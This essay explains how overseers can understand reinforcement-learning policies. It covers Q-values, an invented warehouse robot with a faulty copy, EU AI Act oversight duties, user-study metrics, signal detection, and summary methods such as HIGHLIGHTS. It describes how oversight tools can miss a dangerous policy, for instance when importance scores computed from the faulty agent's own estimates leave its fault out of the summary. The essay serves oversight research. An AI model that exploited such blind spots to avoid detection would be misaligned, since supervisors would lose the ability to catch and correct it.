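# Explaining sequential decision policies to the humans who must oversee them

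## What an overseer has to know about a policy

A sequential decision policy is a rule for choosing one action after another in an environment that those actions change. Game-playing programs, robots, traffic-light controllers and the language-model agents that carry out tasks on a computer all follow such policies. Many of these policies come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Most of the capable ones are neural networks, and nobody can predict what a network will do next by reading its numbers. People are still responsible for these systems. For example, someone decides whether a robot may work on a warehouse floor, watches it there and stops it when it goes wrong. Research on explainable reinforcement learning aims to give this overseer a usable account of what a policy does and why.

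### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Researchers describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state, which for a warehouse robot might include its position, its battery charge and the locations of nearby workers. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. The reward is a number that the designers set, such as a positive number for a delivery and a negative one for a collision. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

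The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next and so on, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a delivery worth 10 points counts as 9 if it is one step away and as about 3.5 if it is ten steps away. Waiting therefore has a price, and a robot will stop for a worker only if it expects a collision to cost more than the delay.

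The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In one large family of methods the agent learns Q-values and then simply takes the action with the highest one. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual learning rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

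After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′, then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum. Because nothing else enters the estimate, a robot that hardly ever met a worker in training has had little chance to learn how much reward it loses by hitting one.

Other methods adjust the policy directly and don't need Q-values, though many train a second network to estimate how good each state is. So an explanation built on Q-values isn't available for every agent.

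### A warehouse robot and its faulty copy

The running example is an invented robot. In the aisles it can go straight, wait or detour, and at its charging dock it can dock, wait or leave. A second robot runs a faulty copy of the first robot's policy that has learned almost no penalty for collisions.

| Situation | Action | Q-value, sound robot | Q-value, faulty copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | go straight | 9.0 | 9.0 |
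| | wait | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| | detour | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Crossing, worker nearby | go straight | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| | wait | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| | detour | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Charging dock | dock | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| | wait | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | leave | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The sound robot waits at the crossing, while the copy drives on. The 5.8-point difference between 3.0 and 8.8 is roughly the expected penalty for a collision, which the copy leaves out. The two robots behave identically in the open aisle and at the dock, and for the same reasons. If no worker came near a crossing during a shift, a supervisor could watch both robots throughout and have no grounds for preferring either. The copy might even look slightly better on number of deliveries, since it never loses time waiting.

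### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classification

Many explanation methods treat a policy like an image classifier, with the state as the input and the action as the label. A person can often check a classifier's label by looking at the image, but an action can be right or wrong for reasons that only show up much later. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu et al., 2022) gives the example of a navigation agent that sends a driver an odd way without explanation. The driver may think the route is a mistake when it is meant to avoid a traffic jam further on.

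A single action also has too many possible explanations. When the robot waits at a crossing, it may be waiting for the worker, or it may wait at every crossing, or at this one because of a mark on the floor. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They trained an agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies, until it regularly finished all or most of the first level. It would approach an enemy and turn off at the last moment, which looked like skilled dodging. The team wanted their software to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and with no enemy there it would have carried on". It could not produce sensible ones, and after much debugging they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent rather than the software.

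So they changed the game by removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, or moving the player somewhere else. The score fell sharply every time, even though a board without enemies should be easier. The agent had memorized good moves for the states it usually met and had no general rule about enemies. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, without knowing what the character would do in a different scene. Anyone who had watched the original game and concluded that the agent avoids enemies would have predicted its behavior well in that game but not in the changed versions.

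There are far too many possible situations for a reviewer to look at them all. A floor of 1,000 squares with one robot and three workers allows a trillion arrangements, and reviewing them at one second each would take more than 30,000 years. Druce and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem when they paired people with an AI helper in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their users had no background in AI and about an hour with the explanation system. Covering the helper's many behaviors across the many courses a game might take was "simply intractable" in that time, so the team had to simplify the scenario.

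Overseers also start with expectations about how a policy will behave. The participants in the team's final study had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and had formed firm expectations from the computer opponents in commercial games. Many of those expectations were badly wrong and hard to change. The same study still found that its explanations improved both people's understanding of the helper and their results when they played alongside it, so I would not read this as a case against explanation.

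### The overseer's tasks

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, shaped much of the field's early work with this kind of user in mind. It planned its explainable AI program in 2015, began the research in 2017 and closed it in 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). An earlier account, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha), describes eleven development teams and two problem areas. In one, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from a system that classifies images and other data. In the other, an operator sends an autonomous system on missions, reviews afterwards what it did and decides which tasks to delegate to it next. Six of the eleven teams worked on the second problem, including three that worked only on that problem.

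Gunning and Aha list the questions such users want to ask: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. They propose judging an explanation partly by whether the user can predict what the system will do and work out how to intervene. For someone overseeing a policy, these needs reduce to six tasks.

| Task | What the warehouse supervisor has to settle |
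|---|---|
| Judge competence | Where does the robot do well, and which areas should it stay out of? |
| Predict actions | What will it do at the next crossing, with a worker two meters away? |
| Identify the goal | Is it trading speed against safety, or only chasing deliveries? |
| Find faults | Is there any situation in which it does something unacceptable? |
| Accept or reject an update | Is the new version better everywhere that matters, or better on average and worse at crossings? |
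| Check a finished run | Did last night's shift go as the log makes it appear? |

Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A supervisor who has learned that the robot always stops at a certain crossing can predict that it will stop there without knowing whether it stops for people or for the painted line, but can't predict what it will do after someone repaints the floor. The faulty copy would pass a competence test based on average deliveries, but a search for faults that included one worker at one crossing would expose it. A study that reports "better understanding" therefore has to specify which task its participants performed.

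### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation explains one decision in one situation. For example, the sound robot might have waited because a worker was close, which made waiting worth 7.5 and going straight only 3.0. A global explanation describes behavior across situations, for example that the robot drives straight through open aisles, waits for people at crossings and charges when it reaches the dock. Local explanations suit someone who has a particular decision to question, but they are of little use to someone who doesn't yet know which decision that should be. In the open aisle, even a perfectly accurate local explanation is the same for both robots.

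Explanations also differ in what they are about. Some are based only on behavior, such as a set of recorded trips past crossings or a rule that someone has fitted to the robot's choices. They need no access to the network, but they are only as good as the range of situations they draw on. Others show part of the agent's computation, such as its Q-values or the parts of a camera image that most affect its choice. These can expose a fault before it causes an accident. An overseer who sees a Q-value of 8.8 for driving past a worker needs little knowledge of the mathematics to see that something is wrong. But a Q-value is the agent's own estimate. The copy's 8.8 is an accurate readout of a bad estimate, and it does not show what will happen at the crossing.

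Some explanations only appear to be of the second kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) discusses systems that learn from examples of people explaining an agent's actions and then produce similar sentences. These sentences may be plausible without having any connection to how the agent decides. The survey warns that they can raise an overseer's trust without giving any grounds for it.

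### How the surveys divide the field

There is no agreed classification of the methods. Older surveys borrowed two distinctions from work on classifiers. The first separates local explanations from global ones. The second separates intrinsic explanations, where the policy itself is readable, such as a short list of rules, from post-hoc ones, which someone adds to an opaque policy after training. Qing and colleagues think these distinctions fit reinforcement learning poorly because they ignore what makes it distinctive, above all the reward and the policy.

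Milani and colleagues sort 49 representative papers by the part of the agent they explain. Feature importance covers the immediate context of a single action. "Learning process and MDP" (Markov decision process) covers the training experiences and the elements of the problem, such as the reward, that led to the behavior. Policy-level explanations cover long-term behavior, which they call less studied but critical for judging an agent's overall competence. Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap, since a policy written as a program explains both single actions and long-term aims. They propose four targets instead: the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task.

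Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and classifies methods first by what they explain (the whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Even simple cases fall into different categories in different schemes. Milani and colleagues classify a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action, as feature importance, while Saulières classifies it as a policy-level explanation.

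I find Saulières's counts more useful for an overseer than the categories. They include 54 works that train a readable policy from the start, 34 that approximate an opaque policy with a readable one, another 54 that explain which features of a state led to an action, and only 13 that explain a sequence. Checking a finished run, one of the six tasks, requires understanding a sequence, so very little research has addressed that task directly.

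### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this list into a legal duty. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* entry in its online guide gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge must be able to

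- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system puts out;
- interpret its output correctly, with whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

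The first item roughly corresponds to judging competence and finding faults. The list does not mention working out what a system is pursuing or comparing two versions of it, and it sets no standard for how accurate an overseer must be. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the item on automation bias, argues that the Act's focus on providers does too little to address how design and context cause over-reliance.

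These requirements are not yet binding. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

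A warehouse robot would probably come under the EU's machinery rules instead. The same regulation takes machinery out of the Act's main regime and obliges the Commission to add matching requirements, including human oversight, to those rules by 2 August 2028. These requirements would cover the robot only if it counts as high-risk, for instance because its AI serves as a safety component.

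## Measuring whether an explanation helps

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but not how to check that they can do it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast checklists with experiments. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training and a warning about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. It takes little effort, but a company could tick every item while its overseer never catches a fault. In an experiment, overseers watch the system for a set time, and the auditor counts how many bad outputs they catch and whether they override the right ones. This takes much more effort, and the result may not hold for another system or workplace. Researchers who develop explanations must also choose between these methods, and only an experiment can show whether an explanation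 helped anyone.

### Turning an oversight task into a test

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, collect tests that have right and wrong answers. They want researchers to measure "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour", which they call actionability. Their list includes the first four tests below. The other two, choosing between agents and detecting faults, cover oversight tasks missing from their list.

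| Test | Question about the warehouse robot | Result of blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | A worker is near the crossing. Will the robot go straight, wait or detour? | 33% correct |
| Goal identification | Which of four goals did its designers train it to pursue? | 25% correct |
| Sub-goal | Is it now making for a shelf, a delivery point or the dock? | 33% correct |
| Change that alters the action | It is waiting. Which of four changes to the scene would make it go straight? | 25% correct |
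| Choice of agent | Which of these two robots should work on the floor? | 50% correct |
| Fault detection | Did anything go wrong in this run? | hit rate equals false-alarm rate |

Next-action prediction is the easiest test to run. The researcher pauses the agent, asks a participant what it will do next and compares the answer with the action the policy chooses. This works in any environment with a manageable number of actions. Gyevnar and Towers object that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so correctly predicting one of them is weak evidence that the participant knows where the agent is heading. The test can also be too easy. If the robot goes straight in nine out of ten sampled moments, a participant who always answers "straight" scores 90% without having learned anything. Only questions about crossings can test whether a participant can tell the sound robot from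 its faulty copy.

To test goal identification, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions and ask participants which agent they are being shown. The answers are easy to mark and the test still works if the environment changes, but researchers have to design each reward function and train an agent on it. The marking is also valid only if the agent learned what its designers rewarded. The Amidar agent had only memorized moves, so the "correct" answer would have misled an overseer.

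Sub-goals suit long tasks better. An explanation can state the next action or the final goal without revealing the sub-goal, so researchers can test more kinds of explanation. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may have to label situations by hand, in which case the score measures agreement with the labelers.

Asking people what change would alter an action tests whether they know what the action depends on. Participants choose a change from a list or edit the scene themselves, and running the policy on the edited scene shows whether they were right. Checking that they found the *smallest* change takes far more computing. A supervisor who can answer this question knows whether the robot is waiting because of the worker or the painted line.

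Researchers have tested policy summaries by asking people to choose the better of two agents, which resembles deciding whether to accept an update. The task needs an agreed definition of "better", because the faulty copy may make more deliveries on average. People who guess will be right about half the time, so a study needs many answers to show a modest improvement.

Researchers test fault detection by mixing faulty runs with sound ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) does this with a coding agent that writes Python functions. Some functions are sound, some have a blatant defect, and others have a silent defect, which breaks a less obvious requirement or fails on an unusual input but still passes the visible checks. The sound functions are essential because a participant could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The method's weakness is that researchers can only plant faults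 they have thought of.

Researchers can record response time alongside any of these tests. It is a very noisy measure of mental effort, and a quick answer is no use if it is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

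Gyevnar and Towers suggest evaluating explanations for people who work alongside an agent by scoring the team's results or counting how often the person and the agent interfere with each other. However, a team can do well without any explanation, and conflicts are hard to count.

### Explanations that contain the answer

A test in which people predict an agent's next action is pointless if the explanation states that action. Researchers must therefore remove the action from the explanation, which Gyevnar and Towers accept is a drawback because some explanations need it. The problem is greatest for counterfactual explanations, which usually consist of the change participants must predict.

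*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations helped people diagnose an agent's failure. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a Minecraft-like world with strange recipes (one ingredient was lava) and had to work out what someone had tampered with. They answered by picking one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of the scene the agent would have needed in order to act correctly. The 33 people without these pictures were right 27% of the time, and the 37 people with them were right 65% of the time.

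That is a large difference, but participants could have achieved much of it by comparing two pictures. This hardly matters if overseers will have the same pictures at work, since the pictures help them diagnose failures. But the result doesn't establish Singh and colleagues' broader claim that the pictures increase people's understanding of the policy. Showing that would require participants to diagnose a new failure without a picture.

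Separating teaching from testing avoids the problem. A supervisor could study the sound robot's Q-values at ten crossings, then predict its action at an eleventh without seeing any Q-values. Gyevnar and Towers use a design like this to illustrate next-action prediction.

### What ratings are good for

It is much easier to ask people how satisfied they are, how well they understood or how confident they feel, but their answers measure only their opinions. In the open aisle, a supervisor could fairly rate either robot's Q-values as a brief, clear and accurate explanation and still be unable to tell the robots apart.

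Researchers have warned since at least 2020 that subjective measures can mislead (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*). Milani and colleagues repeated the warning for reinforcement learning, writing that researchers must find out whether explanations are useful as well as whether people believe they are. Later experiments support them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), participants' ratings of ease and understanding did not track their accuracy, and their confidence tracked it only weakly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not expose the fault.

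Ratings and accuracy sometimes rise together. In the coffee experiment, the group with the pictures was also more satisfied and trusting. But the ratings alone could not have shown that this trust was justified.

Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside objective tests. Ratings show which explanations people prefer and may be willing to adopt, and a supervisor who finds a tool tiresome will probably stop using it. Combined with test scores, confidence ratings also show whether people know when they are likely to be wrong. This matters because an unsure overseer can stop the robot or ask a colleague, while one who is confidently wrong may do worse than someone who had no explanation.

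*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "objective" for measures computed without people. It calls every evaluation by people subjective, even a test in which they predict the agent's decisions. One of its objective measures is fidelity, which it checks by masking the inputs that an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. The paper argues that human tests take time and money, depend on the testers' skill and favor explanations that are merely persuasive. The last point is a good argument against ratings but a weak one against prediction tests, because predictions can be checked against what the agent does. Fidelity is worth measuring, since an unfaithful explanation can mislead, but people may be unable to use even a perfectly faithful one.

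### How often researchers test people

Most researchers who propose an explanation method for reinforcement learning don't test it on people. In each of three counts, a little under a quarter of the papers included a user study: 55 of 238 (Saulières), 12 of 49 (Milani and colleagues), and 16 of 74 (a later count by Milani's group, reported by Towers and colleagues).

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure for explainable AI as a whole, 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers). This is probably much too low, because they looked for human tests only in the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms did not include "user study". They note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. But an earlier review they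 cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five included tests with users, close to the counts for reinforcement learning.

In the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, some researchers had only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared their explanation with an obviously bad one that had grammatical errors or logical flaws. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and several others relied on two or three experts. If studies in reinforcement learning are similar, the share of methods tested on a real oversight task must be well below a quarter.

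### Hit rates, false alarms and rare faults

Accuracy is a poor measure of fault detection when faults are rare. Suppose that 20 of a warehouse's 1,000 runs are faulty, and a supervisor with a new explanation tool flags 65% of the faulty runs and 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Sound runs | 98 | 882 | 980 |

The supervisor is right in 895 of 1,000 cases (89.5%), while someone who accepts every run without looking is right in 98%. The supervisor catches 13 faults and raises 98 false alarms, so having one is still worthwhile if a missed fault is more than about seven and a half times as bad as a false alarm. But somebody has to look into all 111 flags to find those 13 faults.

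Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence, separates two things that accuracy mixes up. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is how well the supervisor can tell faulty runs from sound ones. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the supervisor wants before flagging a run. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and z the function that turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve, then

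d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.67 and c is about 0.45. A positive c means the person is reluctant to flag runs. Someone who flags runs at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0 however many runs they flag.

Now suppose the tool makes the supervisor more reluctant to flag faults but no better at telling faulty runs from sound ones. If d′ stays at 1.67 and the false-alarm rate is 2%, the hit rate drops to 35%. The supervisor catches 7 faults instead of 13, yet accuracy rises from 89.5% to 96.7%, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would call this an improvement.

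The best criterion depends on how rare faults are and what each kind of error costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule. Applied to the robot, it tells the supervisor to flag a run when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty run as from a sound one, where

β* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

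With 20 faults in 1,000 runs, the first factor is 49. If the second factor is 1, so that a missed fault and a false alarm matter equally, the supervisor should flag a run only when the evidence favors a fault by at least 49 to 1. At a d′ of 1.67, the supervisor would then catch one or two of the 20 faults. If a missed fault matters 49 times as much as a false alarm, β* falls to 1, and the same supervisor should catch about 16 faults and raise nearly 200 false alarms.

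The same paper covers the case where a participant catches every planted fault, which gives a hit rate of 1 and an infinite d′. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, and to correct the false-alarm rate in the same way. This works badly when faults are very rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs are faulty, someone who accepts every run gets a d′ of about 1.3, only because sound runs so outnumber faulty ones. A study needs a reasonable number of faults, and it should report the raw counts.

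Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems in general. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used the method with 290 participants who solved word puzzles by judging whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. One group worked alone and four had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But the three groups that received a recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 below that of the group without AI. The fourth group explored the evidence without a recommendation and had roughly the same criterion as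 people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It may not have been harmful, since people without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present, and a lower criterion may have suited the task. The result still shows that groups with equal accuracy can make different kinds of errors.

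The share of faulty cases in a study can shift people's criterion for reporting a fault. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. Targets typically appear in half of the trials in laboratory studies, but in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport checks. Making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%, mainly because people become more reluctant to report one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a fourfold increase in the miss rate in an artificial baggage task when targets fell from 50% to 1% of trials, and adds that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers. Feedback seems to play a large part, since in several of the experiments Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when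 people learned whether their answers were right.

If this carries over to reviewing an agent's runs, a study in which half the runs are faulty will overstate the hit rate of a supervisor who sees one faulty run in fifty. But at that realistic rate, each participant would have to review 1,000 runs to see 20 faults. A workable compromise is to estimate sensitivity in a study with many faults, then check the hit rate in a smaller study where faults are rare.

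### Controls and sample size

Gyevnar and Towers recommend a "no explanation" condition in every study, partly to catch questions that people can answer without help. Beating chance isn't enough to show that an explanation helps, since people in the coffee experiment who didn't see the pictures scored 27% against a chance level of about 6%. The control group should get everything except the explanation, as it did there. A stricter control group gets a plain description of the agent's next action, which tests whether information about the agent's decision-making adds anything.

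Researchers must also decide whether each participant sees one condition or all of them. Singh and colleagues used a between-subject design, with different people in each group. Nothing carries over from one condition to the other, but the groups have to be large because people vary a lot in ability. Towers and colleagues used a within-subject design, in which all 100 participants saw all four kinds of explanation in random order. This needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, but participants remember what they learned from earlier explanations, such as that the robot stops for workers. Using different agents or tasks in each condition reduces this problem, as does varying the order systematically, which *Looks Fine to Me* does with its sound, silently defective and blatantly defective tasks. Separate groups are safer when an explanation is meant to teach people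 about one particular policy.

The number of participants depends mostly on the size of the improvement that researchers want to detect. Suppose each person answers one question, and an explanation raises the share of correct answers from p₁ = 50% to p₂ = 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

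This comes to 167 people per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170, or 340 in all. Asking each person several questions reduces the number needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. With ten questions each and a correlation of 0.2 between a person's answers, one person's ten answers give about as much information as 3.6 answers from different people, so each group needs about 48 people. Singh and colleagues' 70 participants were enough to detect a jump from 27% to 65%, but with one question per person, a study of that size would detect a rise from 50% to 65% only about one time in four.

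## Choosing which moments of behavior to watch

Watching a robot is the most direct way to learn what it does, but most of what it does is uneventful. It may drive through open aisles for an hour before it meets a worker at a crossing. A policy summary saves the supervisor time by showing only a few recorded moments. People generalize from those moments to everything they didn't see, so a bad selection can mislead them even when every clip is genuine.

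### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that later studies use as a standard baseline. It runs the trained agent in simulation and keeps clips of the moments when the choice of action matters most. The importance of a state is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A large gap means that the worst action would cost the agent a lot of future reward. For the two warehouse robots, the calculation gives:

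| Situation | Importance, sound robot | Importance, faulty copy |
|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 9.0 − 8.0 = 1.0 | 9.0 − 8.0 = 1.0 |
| Crossing, worker nearby | 7.5 − 3.0 = 4.5 | 8.8 − 7.8 = 1.0 |
| Charging dock | 7.0 − 4.0 = 3.0 | 7.0 − 4.0 = 3.0 |

The algorithm then builds the summary while the simulations run. The numbers below are the settings from Amir and Amir's experiments.

1. Set a budget of five clips and run 50 simulated games.
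2. Compute the importance of each new state. If the summary has room, add a clip of that state. If the summary is full, add the clip only if the state is more important than the least important one already there, which then drops out.
3. Include some context. Each clip covers 40 states: 29 before the important one, the state itself and 10 after it. A robot standing still means little to viewers who haven't seen the worker approach.
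4. After choosing a state, ignore all others until 50 states later, so that clips don't overlap.

The gap can make the algorithm miss important moments. Suppose it picks a moment at the dock, and the robot reaches a more important crossing 20 states later. The algorithm will skip the crossing, and the clip of the dock will end before the robot gets there. A similar crossing will usually come up in another run, but the algorithm could miss a situation that comes up only once in 50 runs.

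A bigger problem is repetition. Every crossing with a worker scores 4.5 for the sound robot and every docking scores 3.0, so a five-clip summary would probably show five crossings. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. Crossings are then compared mainly with other crossings, so the summary can also include a docking. The variant needs a measure of similarity between states, such as the distance between their feature lists.

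### When the agent's own values hide the fault

With a budget of one clip, the sound robot's summary shows it waiting for a worker. The faulty copy's summary shows it docking, because the importance of the crossing has dropped from 4.5 to 1.0. HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the same bad estimates that make the copy dangerous, so a supervisor who sees only the copy's summary will see a competent docking.

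Showing more clips doesn't reliably help. With five clips, the basic algorithm would probably show the copy docking five times. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is more likely to include the crossing, but only if its similarity measure distinguishes a crossing with a worker from an empty aisle. Otherwise the crossing competes with aisle clips that also score 1.0, and the algorithm replaces a clip only with one that scores higher.

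Amir and Amir note that a poor agent may assign little importance to states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the importance values of several agents. Averaging the two robots' values gives the crossing 2.75, still below the dock's 3.0, so a one-clip summary would leave out the crossing. Taking the higher of the two values gives the crossing 4.5 and puts it first. Neither rule helps if both agents learned from the same faulty reward.

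People can also determine which situations are important. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) suggests asking people to program their own agents for the task and seeing which situations their programs treat differently. Most people who programmed a warehouse robot would include a rule about workers, so the crossing would count as important whatever the copy's Q-values were. The paper also suggests letting users ask for situations of their choice. That would expose the copy at once if the supervisor thought to ask about crossings.

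A single absurd action can also dominate the formula, even when the agent is sound. If the robot could also ram the shelves in an open aisle, with a Q-value of −10, the aisle's importance would jump from 1.0 to 19 and clips of ordinary driving would fill the summary. Amir and Amir suggest using the variance of the Q-values instead.

### What the Pac-Man experiments tested

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents they had trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose which one should play for them. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents.

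The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler selections, the first five clips of play and five random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. An odds ratio of 12.09 would raise a 50% success rate to 92%, and a ratio of 2.38 would raise it to 70%.

The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one. The weakest and strongest agents differed so much that random clips were often enough to tell them apart, while the two weaker agents were hard to distinguish with any summary.

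The first clips were especially misleading for the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and participants mistook this for bad play. One predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game before its opponent's. This matters in practice because most people would probably watch from the beginning if they had no summary.

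The second experiment, with 48 people, tested the diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the hardest pair, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic algorithm. The two versions did not differ significantly for the other two pairs. Both versions beat random clips, with odds ratios of 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 for the basic algorithm.

In the second experiment, people chose better with basic HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The same was true in the first experiment for the one pair where HIGHLIGHTS significantly beat random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see only a short summary don't realize how much it leaves out.

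Many participants also based their choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man. A viewer can't tell from one clip whether the event happens in every game or in one out of 50. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, which would be easy to add as a caption.

Both experiments tested how well participants could judge competence. The three agents differed only in how long they had trained, and "better" meant a higher score. None of them had a harmful habit, so the results don't show that HIGHLIGHTS helps an overseer detect one. The importance calculation for the warehouse robots suggests that HIGHLIGHTS could fail badly at this.

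Researchers have since combined HIGHLIGHTS clips with bars that show reward components and with saliency maps, which mark the inputs an agent relies on. They have also selected clips in which two agents disagree. Others have extended summaries to teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how such teams coordinated. They did better with the new summaries than with a baseline, but rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

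### Critical states

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) presented a similar idea in the same year as HIGHLIGHTS. A critical state is one where it matters a great deal which action the agent takes. The measure is the highest Q-value minus the average, so one absurd action has less influence, and a state is critical if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. For the sound robot, the crossing scores 2.0, the dock about 1.7 and the aisle 0.5. For the faulty copy, the crossing scores 0.6. With a threshold of 1, the crossing and the dock are critical for the sound robot, but only the dock is critical for the faulty copy.

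Their other measure needs only the policy's action probabilities. A state is critical if the entropy of those probabilities is low. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. This measure works only if training rewarded the agent for acting randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. Many policies always take the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. Even with suitably trained agents, Huang and colleagues found the Q-value measure more reliable.

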